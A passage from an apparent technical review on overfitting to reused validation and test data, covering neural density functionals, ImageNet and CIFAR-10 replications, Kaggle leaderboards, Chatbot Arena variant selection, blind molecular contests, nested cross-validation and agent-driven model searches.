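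Microsoft's neural functional Skala has far more training data. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, report an error of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, lower than that of the best hybrids, with less computation. They also say that neural functionals improve systematically as the training set grows.

Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, tested two versions of Skala while developing a rival family of functionals called CIDER. Their main test used 68 sets from GSCDB137, excluding transition metals, total atomic energies and anything that duplicates GMTKN55. They also calculated the vibrational frequency of the oxygen molecule, measured at 1,580 cm⁻¹, and the energies of attaching a proton at different places on an iron–sulfur cluster.

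| Functional | GMTKN55 (WTMAD-2, kcal/mol) | 68 GSCDB137 sets (mean NER) | Oxygen vibration (cm⁻¹) | Iron–sulfur error (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skala 1.0 | not given | 1.62 | 1,725 | 53.5 |
| Skala 1.1 | 2.80 | 1.45 | 1,725 | 15.1 |
| ωB97M-V | 3.23 | 0.99 | 1,713 | 41.2 |
| B3LYP | not given | 2.14 | 1,628 | 9.8 |
| PBE0 | not given | 2.51 | 1,726 | 12.5 |

Skala 1.1 is clearly better than B3LYP and PBE0 on the GSCDB137 sets, so its accuracy is not confined to GMTKN55. But it is 13% better than ωB97M-V on GMTKN55 and 47% worse on the other sets. Overfitting to GMTKN55 is one of at least three possible reasons for this reversal.

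The two scores weight their data differently, and ωB97M-V has an advantage in the second. Removing GMTKN55 from GSCDB137 leaves many sets that came from MGCDB84, the database that Mardirossian and Head-Gordon used to fit and choose ωB97M-V. Skala may also have an advantage, because Abdallah and colleagues found that some of the reactions overlap with data listed in Skala 1.1's documentation. Neither functional's score is a clean test, and the sizes of the two advantages are unknown. A comparison using only sets that neither team used would be more reliable.

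Abdallah and colleagues looked for signs of overtraining in the spread of the errors. A functional that fits part of a collection very closely and does badly on the rest has a high root-mean-square error compared with its mean absolute error. After scaling both against typical hybrids, the ratio is 1.14 for Skala 1.1 and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the hybrids. The ratio is an ambiguous sign, however, because a few difficult molecules can raise it as easily as overtraining can. The heavily fitted CF22D has a ratio of 0.96, while revDSD-PBEP86-D4, a double hybrid, has the highest of all at 1.69.

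The oxygen molecule shows more clearly how a model's accuracy can differ between properties. Skala 1.1 predicts the energy needed to separate the two atoms to within 0.03 electronvolts of the reference value, but its vibrational frequency is 145 cm⁻¹ too high and its bond length slightly too short. An accurate energy at one distance is weak evidence that the model correctly predicts how steeply the energy rises on either side. PBE0, which was not fitted to molecules, has almost the same error in the vibrational frequency, so Skala's error need not come from its training.

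Skala 1.1 is far more accurate than version 1.0 on the iron–sulfur cluster, though this comparison averages only three energy differences in one compound. B3LYP and PBE0 are more accurate than both versions. The large change between versions suggests that good results on ordinary molecules are a poor guide to how a neural functional behaves on such metal clusters.

The rival CIDER functional, CIDER26C, had a large gap between its validation and test scores despite very little selection. Abdallah and colleagues trained it on GMTKN55 and parts of GSCDB137, and used a validation set only to monitor a few rounds of retraining. Its NER was 1.43 on that validation set and 2.15 on the test set. Validation scores stayed between 1.43 and 1.47 after the first round of retraining, so choosing the best round could have lowered the validation score by only a few hundredths through luck. The test set was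 not generally harder either, since three ordinary hybrids scored slightly better on it (2.03 to 2.08) than on the two sets combined (2.06 to 2.22). Most likely, the validation data happened to resemble CIDER26C's training data more closely than the test data did.

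## Machine-learned predictors tested on freshly collected data

Later chemical data usually differ in kind from the data used to develop a model, so overfitting and distribution shift are hard to tell apart. In 2018 and 2019, image recognition researchers tried to avoid this problem by repeating the process that had produced two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For almost ten years, developers had scored new classifiers on the same images from these collections and built on whatever scored well, so the images had in effect become validation data. Most developers used ImageNet's official validation set both for tuning and for reporting results.

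### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on new pictures in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more models and added ImageNet, a larger collection.

The new CIFAR-10 test set contained 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the research team labelled the pictures, following the instructions given to the original student labellers.

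For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. They then paid online workers to look at grids of 48 pictures and mark those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The team mixed some original ImageNet pictures into the grids to estimate selection frequencies for the old pictures as well. They then drew ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies matching those of the old ones.

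Every model did worse on the new images:

| Collection | Model | Accuracy on old images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
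| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Such a drop has three possible causes: selection had inflated the old scores, the new images were harder, or the new sample was unlucky. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way.

Comparing models helps to tell whether scores fell because the new images are harder or because the models were overfitted to the old ones. Harder images lower every model's score, including the scores of models that nobody tuned on the old images. Overfitting should hurt the newest models most, because they followed the longest run of tuning. If much of their progress came from a chance fit to the old images, their lead over older models would shrink on the new ones.

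The models' rankings hardly changed on the new images, and the better models' leads did not shrink. PNASNet was 26.4 points ahead of AlexNet on the old images and 28.2 points ahead on the new ones. Across all models, one extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.11 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were harder and that years of reusing the old ones had caused little overfitting.

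The CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69 makes the newest models look as if they had gained ground, but this depends on the scale. Counted as errors, the best model's rate grew 2.8 times, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model grew only 1.9 times. By that measure the newest model looks overfitted. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that suggests a better scale. Suppose that the difficulty of images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, and that a classifier of skill s labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Then

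accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + v) )

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The four CIFAR-10 models in the table fall by 0.44 to 0.47 on this scale, although their accuracy drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points, so a uniform increase in difficulty is enough to explain the CIFAR-10 results. The four ImageNet models fall by 0.31 to 0.36, with the largest fall for the newest, PNASNet. Its extra fall compared with AlexNet is equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and could reflect slight overfitting or more varied images.

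Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would miss overfitting that raised every model's score equally. Equal overfitting seems unlikely for models with such different histories. The Fisher vector method, which was in use before neural networks became dominant, presumably had far less tuning on these images than PNASNet, yet its accuracy fell by about as much.

### Why the new ImageNet pictures were harder

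Recht and colleagues showed how sensitive the scores are to the choice of pictures by building two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
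| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The rule alone can change accuracy by 14 points, about the range covered by all the tested convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet. But the first set was supposed to match the old images in selection frequency, so its large drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per picture, some pictures get a high frequency by luck. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for quality, but the new Flickr pool was unfiltered and contained many more doubtful ones. A new picture with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an old one to have reached it by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many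 fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The results for these coins match those of two-headed coins, but about half of their later flips will be tails.

The same effect makes a density functional chosen for its low error look more accurate than it is, but here it acts on the test images. In a simplified version of the problem with n workers per image and a pool described by constants α and β, only a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the chosen images follows the intended distribution, and the rest are like the unfiltered pool. In one of Engstrom and colleagues' illustrations, with ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the chosen images are no better than unfiltered ones.

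"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" (Engstrom et al., 2020) remeasured how often workers judged that an image matched its label, using 40 workers per image. The averages were 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. The new images were therefore less clear than the old ones. Reweighting them to match the old images reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 percentage points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

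The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the images, from overfitting, or from noise that the correction does not cover, such as some workers being stricter than others. The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so newer ImageNet models kept their lead but did not extend it. If the slope were 0.92, the bottom of that range, about two of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would have disappeared on the new images. The data therefore rule out a large overfitting effect that grows with tuning, but not one of a point or two.

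### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of rebuilding a test set. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public and a private part and releases all of them without labels, so contestants don't know which is which. The leaderboard shows only the public scores during the contest, but the private scores decide the winner. Contestants can use the public part as a validation set, which leaves the private part as a test set whose scores they haven't used to tune their models.

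*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, private accuracy rose with public accuracy. Most average differences between the two were within two percentage points, and they were as often negative as positive.

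The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of 24,532 submissions had public accuracies about one point higher than their private ones. With 59,657 public examples and accuracies around 55%, the ceiling σ√(2 ln k) for choosing the single best of that many fixed submissions is 0.9 points. Selection alone should produce a smaller gap here, because the submissions were surely correlated and the gap applies to a whole tenth of them, so some of it probably came from contestants adapting to the leaderboard. In a speech-recognition contest, the top submissions had private accuracies about one point higher than their public ones, but chance could explain that because the public part had only 3,171 examples.

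Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Surprisingly large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which were made without feedback from earlier ones. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern. But most of the gaps were small, and with very large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically surprising.

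In five accuracy contests the public scores were clearly higher on average:

- A contest to identify floor surfaces from robot sensors did not have a truly random split.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people.
- One contest had a public part of 90 examples.
- Two had private parts of 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. The brain recordings are the closest parallel to chemistry, because recordings from one person resemble one another much as reactions in one family do. As a result, 4,000 recordings may provide little more information than seven independent cases.

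Based on the contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. MGCDB84 has about 3,000 validation points, many of them closely related. Roelofs and colleagues also left out contests in which the answer is a number, which would have been the closest match to predicting reaction energies.

### Why reuse did so little harm

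In the theoretical worst case, adaptive selection does far more damage than these studies found. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference.

The simplest explanation is the size of the test sets. A classifier with 75.6% accuracy, the average for the ImageNet models, has a standard error of only 0.19 points on 50,000 images, so choosing the best of 1,000 fixed candidates would inflate the measured accuracy by at most 0.7 points on average. Size therefore explains why ordinary selection did little harm, but it does not fully explain why feedback over many years did not add up to more. Even on 50,000 yes-or-no questions, combining 1,000 random predictors by the voting scheme described earlier would gain about 4.5 points.

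Using revealed scores to overfit a test set is harder when there are many classes. An attacker can reverse the answers of a two-class predictor that is usually wrong, but with 1,000 classes, learning that one label is wrong leaves 999 others. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* shows that for m classes, n test examples and k revealed scores, the limit on bias falls from about √(k/n) to about √(k/(mn)) as long as k is below roughly n/m. Above that, the limit grows in proportion to k/n.

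In practice, a good classifier narrows the choice to a few plausible labels, which restores some of the attacker's advantage. The most effective attack in the study exploited this by choosing only between a classifier's top two guesses for each image. After 5,000 scores, it had overfitted ImageNet by about 3 points, compared with about 10 for the voting scheme on a test set of the same size made up of yes-or-no questions. Developers honestly trying to improve a model would be unlikely to do anything this elaborate by accident.

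Similarity between models also limits overfitting. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that two classifiers were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

They then calculated how many fixed models one could score on ImageNet and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. The standard bound gives 257,397 models, and accounting for the measured similarity gives about four times as many. Because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, this is equivalent to a margin only about 5% narrower for the same number of models. A stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, raises the number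 to about 100 million.

The effect on expected optimism is larger. Agreement of 85% at this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors, which multiplies expected optimism by √(1 − 0.6), or 0.63. Mania and colleagues also examined an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Its 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images. At their average accuracy of 96.9%, independent errors would give 94% agreement, so the correlation is again about 0.6.

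Recht and colleagues mention two further reasons: developers may in effect follow the Ladder's procedure, as Blum and Hardt proposed, and standard training methods may produce only a limited range of models. The replication results fit both reasons but cannot show which matters more.

These protections are weaker for density functionals. The validation sets are much smaller, and the protection from having many classes does not apply because a reaction energy is a number, not a class. Only the similarity between candidates clearly still helps.

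### Publishing only the best variant

A leaderboard can also collect new test data continuously. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter a request, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

where β measures a model's strength. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

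In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some companies could still benefit from selection, because they tested several unreleased variants on the site and published only the best. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

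They simulated the benefit by drawing the scores of many variants around an average of 1,200 and keeping the highest. The size of the gain is unclear because their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures cannot come from the same simulation, since more variants should give a larger gain.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rightly objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that the gain depends on that choice. The simulation also mixes two kinds of gain. If the variants differ in quality, picking the best one produces a better model, and that part of the gain will last, so only the part due to lucky votes is validation-score overfitting.

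Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of chance in a live experiment on LMArena by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 and identical copies would typically differ by 12 points. The difference is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from such noise. At this level of noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

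The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both finalists in their internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. That implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible if the Cohere variants had far fewer votes. As LMArena notes, the bias fades as new votes arrive after release, but it fades slowly if the earlier votes still count. After 2,000 new votes, three-fifths of the original bias would remain, or nearly 7 points. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Calculating the published score only from votes cast after the variant was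 chosen would remove the bias.

Singh and colleagues also say that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, while LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. LMArena had said in an earlier reply that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this does not address the main problem, because a company can see the scores before choosing which model to release.

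New votes cannot correct for training a model to suit the Arena's users. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from none to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself. In any case, the gain comes from training on similar data, so it would persist on new requests of the same kind.

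### Blind contests for molecular predictions

In a blind contest, organisers withhold the answers until entrants have submitted their predictions. The best-known examples are CASP, for protein structures, and the blind tests of crystal structure prediction. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) recommends more blind contests for models of atoms and molecules. The test answers cannot be in the training data, although information can still leak if the new molecules closely resemble old ones. The main drawback is that these contests take a lot of work to run, especially if the organisers have to arrange new measurements.

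A large recent example is a contest run by the open-science project OpenADMET, using unpublished data that Expansion Therapeutics supplied from its own drug research. Participants predicted nine ADMET properties, including solubility and how quickly the liver clears a compound. ADMET properties describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. According to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge*, more than 370 teams took part, and the data contained 25,000 measurements on over 7,000 compounds.

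The contest had the same two stages as Kaggle's. Teams could see their scores on a live leaderboard from October 2025, but Collaborative Drug Discovery's *ExpansionRx–OpenADMET Blind Challenge* (2025) explains that a separate held-out set would decide the final ranking in January 2026. Each team also had its own validation error, usually calculated on training compounds it had set aside. If the validation error is much lower than both contest errors, the new compounds are probably harder to predict or different in kind from the training compounds. If the leaderboard error is also much lower than the final error, and the gap is wider than for a simple model submitted once and never adjusted, the team has probably overfitted to the leaderboard.

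Changes in rank are less informative. Swain, a member of OpenADMET's staff, warns in *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* that the margins between the top entries were often smaller than the noise in the data. Two equally good entries can therefore swap places between the live and final rankings without any overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues avoided using rank changes on Kaggle for the same reason.

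Even the winner's final score is slightly too good, because it is the best of about 370 scores. Luck improved it by at most 3.4 standard errors, and probably by less because the entries are correlated.

A good final score also does not show which part of a team's method produced it. Merck's team, which came second, added its own proprietary measurements to the contest data. Its result is fair evidence of how well the whole system predicts these compounds, but another team using the same type of network without those measurements should not expect the same accuracy.

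A contest's test data are blind only until the answers are published. *Mol-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a new model for molecules, already uses data from this contest and two others as benchmarks, including OpenADMET's contest on activation of the pregnane X receptor, a protein involved in drug interactions. For data without an official split, *Mol-JEPA* grouped similar molecules and assigned each group entirely to training or testing. This limits leakage between the two sets, but the contest data still become another validation set once developers compare models on the published answers and keep the best.

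## Controlled selection experiments with machine-learned predictors

Some researchers have run model selection themselves, or reanalysed complete records of it, with test data set aside from the start. They can therefore compare validation and test errors throughout the search, whereas contest organisers see only what teams submit.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave an early demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They used artificial data, points in a plane belonging to one of two classes, so that they could calculate a classifier's true error almost exactly. The classifier had three hyperparameters, settings that stay fixed while a program fits the model's parameters. For each of 1,000 separate samples of 64 points, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the error in four-fold cross-validation, which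 leaves out each quarter of the sample in turn.

Averaged over the 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. This type of classifier could come close to the best possible accuracy. With 4,096 training points and hyperparameters tuned to the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of points, compared with 12.38% for the best possible classifier. Cross-validation scores a model on points left out of its fit, so the late rise in true error came from choosing hyperparameters that happened to suit the 64 points.

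Cawley and Talbot explain the result by splitting the expected squared error of a selection score into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Researchers often recommend leave-one-out cross-validation because its score is almost unbiased. But overstating every model's error by 0.5 kcal/mol would not change which model scores best. Random variation does more harm because it can lower one model's score and raise another's, changing their ranking. Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance matters at least as much as low bias. They also found that overfitting the selection score often reduced performance by as much as the differences between learning algorithms, so a fair comparison has to test each algorithm together with its selection method.

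### Nested cross-validation

Their remedy is to repeat the selection from scratch every time a model is fitted to a new sample. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops. Suppose a chemist has 60 molecules and 20 possible settings for a model:

1. Set aside 12 of the molecules.
2. Score all 20 settings by four-fold cross-validation on the other 48, and pick the one with the lowest error.
3. Fit the model with that setting to all 48 molecules, and score it on the 12 set aside.
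4. Repeat with each of the other four groups of 12.

The errors, in kcal/mol, might come out like this:

| Group set aside | Setting picked | Error that got it picked | Error on the 12 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.71 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.74 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Average | | 1.70 | 2.03 |

A chemist who reported the score used for selection would claim an error of about 1.70, but the procedure's error is about 2.03. To get a final model, the chemist runs step 2 once more on all 60 molecules. The figure of 2.03 describes the whole procedure rather than one particular model, and the procedure picked three different settings in five tries. Getting this extra information takes 405 fits, compared with 100 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same settings.

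The method works only if every choice that uses the data happens inside the outer loop. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* gives the example of a modeller who uses all the data to discard the least important input variables one at a time, then cross-validates only the resulting models. Cross-validation then cannot measure the effect of discarding variables. Chemists would also need to keep related molecules in the same group. An automated search can start afresh in each round, which a person who has already studied all the data cannot do.

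### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

An inflated score does not always mean a worse model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two problems. Take a search that tries four settings:

| Setting | Validation error | Test error | Lowest validation error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (default) | 0.200 | 0.210 | Yes |
| Second | 0.180 | 0.190 | Yes |
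| Third | 0.185 | 0.180 | No |
| Fourth | 0.170 | 0.200 | Yes |

The search ends with the fourth setting, whose validation-test gap is 0.030. Schneider and colleagues call this gap meta-overfitting. Overtuning is the increase in test error from continuing past an earlier leader, a setting that had the lowest validation error up to that point. The second setting was once the leader, and its test error of 0.190 is 0.010 lower than the fourth's, so the overtuning is 0.010. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error that any leader made over the first setting. That improvement was 0.020, so the relative overtuning is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the final model has a higher test error than the first. Test regret is the difference in test error between the final setting and the best of all the settings tried. It is 0.020 here because the third setting had the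 lowest test error but never led.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large studies, all of which had used random search or a fixed grid. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% had a relative overtuning above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others over half of the searches showed overtuning and more than 15% had a relative overtuning above 1.

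These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches that never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless values. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all searches. The share of harmful searches could be higher, since some of the excluded searches may have ended below their starting point.

Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect. Overtuning is defined using true errors, but the records contain only errors measured on finite test sets, and the lowest of several measured errors is low partly by chance. Measured overtuning would therefore usually be above zero even if every leader in a search were equally good.

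Random searches and grids do not respond to earlier scores, so this reanalysis provides little evidence about adaptive selection. Schneider and colleagues also summarise a comparison by Schröder and colleagues of random search and Bayesian optimization (which uses past scores to decide what to try next). On 64 data sets, Bayesian optimization chose models with slightly better test results but larger gaps between validation and test scores.

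### Thirty-six molecular properties

Language-model agents can change much more than hyperparameters. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents try to improve a strong standard model on 36 endpoints from the TDC, MoleculeNet and Polaris collections. Each endpoint is a property to predict, such as solubility or how quickly the liver clears a drug.

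The agents worked in three separate searches. In one, they could change only the features that describe molecules; in another, only the model's code; and in the third, they could only add training data from outside sources. A program restored all other files before each trial. TDC had about 100 trials per search, and the other two collections had a target of 30.

Ning and colleagues took from each search the version with the highest average validation gain across a collection. They froze it, refitted it to the training data and scored it once on test molecules whose measured values the agents had never seen. They also "routed" each endpoint to the search that gave it the highest validation gain, or to the unchanged model if no gain exceeded 0.005. Each cell in the table gives the validation gain followed by the test gain. A gain of 0.01 means an average improvement of 1% over the standard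 model's score.

| What the agents changed | TDC (22 endpoints) | MoleculeNet (10 endpoints) | Polaris (4 endpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.028 → −0.014 |
| Model code | 0.041 → 0.003 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 0.066 → 0.042 |
| Added data | 0.032 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.022 → −0.019 |
| Routed | 0.054 → 0.013 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.042 |

All three routed gains stay positive on the test data. Selection did not inflate these test gains, because Ning and colleagues scored each frozen version only once, but chance could still account for much of them. Almost 60% of the TDC gain comes from one endpoint, whether the enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down a drug. Without FreeSolv, a set of hydration energies, the MoleculeNet gain would be slightly negative. The standard errors of the three gains, estimated from the scatter between endpoints, are about 0.012, 0.016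 and 0.013. Only the Polaris gain, which is positive on all four endpoints, is well above zero relative to its standard error.

A control experiment makes the Polaris result more convincing. Ning and colleagues ran a standard automatic tuning program on the same features with the same number of trials. Its test gain was 0.010, or 0.006 when it also used the agents' way of rescaling the target values. The agents had averaged the model's predictions over several random starts, which reduces noise for any molecule, so the benefit should carry over to new data.

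Ning and colleagues attribute the two most striking losses to different causes. They interpret the fall from 0.041 to 0.003 for model code on TDC as selection noise, because the agents picked the best of 100 trials on small validation sets. They attribute the fall in gain from 0.022 to −0.019 for added data on Polaris to distribution shift, because the new measurements came from other laboratory tests and made the training data less like the test data.

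The results for individual endpoints give some support to the first explanation. Routing sent 13 TDC endpoints to the model-code search. Grouped by size, they look like this:

| Training molecules | Endpoints | Average validation gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5 | 0.089 | −0.044 |
| Over 1,000 | 8 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The larger endpoints kept nearly all of their gain. The five smaller ones, with roughly 100 to 200 validation molecules each, all did worse than the standard model on the test data. Selection noise should be greatest where the validation sets are smallest. Routing increases the contrast somewhat, because it favours endpoints where this search did well by chance.

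The history of the search fits selection noise less well. Ning and colleagues also tested earlier leading versions. Version 6 had a validation gain of 0.021 and a test gain of −0.014, a gap of 0.035. Version 44 had gains of 0.035 and 0.002, a gap of 0.033. If the version numbers count trials and the scores were independent, the part of the winning version's validation gain expected from luck should have grown by about 70% between the two. Instead, the improvement carried over to the test data in full. Ning and colleagues note that the gap was there from the first version and still consider this consistent with selection noise. The gap could equally come from an early change that suited the validation molecules better than the test molecules, which would be a form of shift.

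The case for distribution shift is weaker on Polaris, because the validation and test molecules come from the same Biogen data set and were split by a similar rule, which kept molecules with the same core structure together. Outside data that differ from the test molecules should therefore also differ from the validation molecules and lower both scores. The feature search added no data but shows nearly the same reversal, from 0.028 to −0.014.

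The filter that protected the test set may have contributed to the difference. It removed outside molecules identical to any training, validation or test molecule, and rejected whole files containing more than 5% of an endpoint's test molecules. It also removed close relatives of test molecules, but not of validation molecules. The added data could therefore improve predictions for validation molecules by including their close relatives, which the filter ruled out for test molecules.

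The design shows which gains carry over and which kind of change produced them, but it cannot separate selection noise from shift. The researchers could have separated them by splitting the validation molecules at random and showing the agents only one half. Any drop in the gains from that half to the hidden half would measure the effect of selection, and a further drop on the test set would point to shift.

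### Short instructions and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues tested their description-length argument on eight tasks that included classifying images, predicting incomes from census data and training a small language model. One agent, the explorer, used validation scores to search for a good model. A second agent read the record of the search and wrote instructions of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third, the reproducer, received the instructions and the training data but not the validation data or the explorer's code.

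The explorers reached a new best score 41 times, and in 38 of these cases the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. The three failures were on image tasks. Reproducers given no instructions only matched the explorers' first attempts, so the instructions contained useful information. In the language-model task, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, yet 16 tokens of instructions were enough to reproduce its result. Eight-token instructions omitted details such as the batch size, and performance dropped sharply.

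Bertran and colleagues then tried to produce overfitting. They told the explorers to maximize the validation score above all else and gave them the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate test data. Reproducers with 128-token instructions fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38. They also fell that far short at six of the other 64, so the test for overfitting had a false-alarm rate of 9%.

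If a fresh agent can rebuild a result from a few words, the result comes mainly from general choices, such as network type and learning rate, that work with the training data alone. The overfitted explorers had trained their models on validation examples, so their advantage depended on the labels of those particular examples. The short instructions could not convey these labels, and the reproducers did not have them.

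These runs show that the check detects training on validation data, the crudest form of leakage, but not that it detects a lucky choice among candidates fitted without that data. In the opening example of five functionals, the instruction "use functional C" is very short, yet anyone who followed it would get the same misleading error of 1.62 on the same 36 reactions. A short description limits how much luck can improve a validation score but does not rule it out. The formal limit is loose, at about 20 percentage points for 5,000 validation examples and a description of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. For the ordinary runs, the better evidence against overfitting is that validation and test scores stayed close together throughout.

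The check is also coarse for chemistry, where rival functionals often differ by less than 5%. It would be more useful for testing a formula with dozens of frozen coefficients, like the one from Duston and colleagues' single-population search, because a short instruction could not include the coefficients' values.

In a separate experiment on eight tasks, explorers that received only the one-bit Ladder's replies, "improved" or "not improved", matched or slightly outperformed explorers that saw full scores on every task's test data. On the five classification tasks, validation and test accuracy differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. The smallest validation set in the experiment had 5,000 examples, so large improvements were easy to recognize. One-bit replies might be less informative in a search where most real improvements are smaller than the noise.

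### Choosing by test score on MLE-bench

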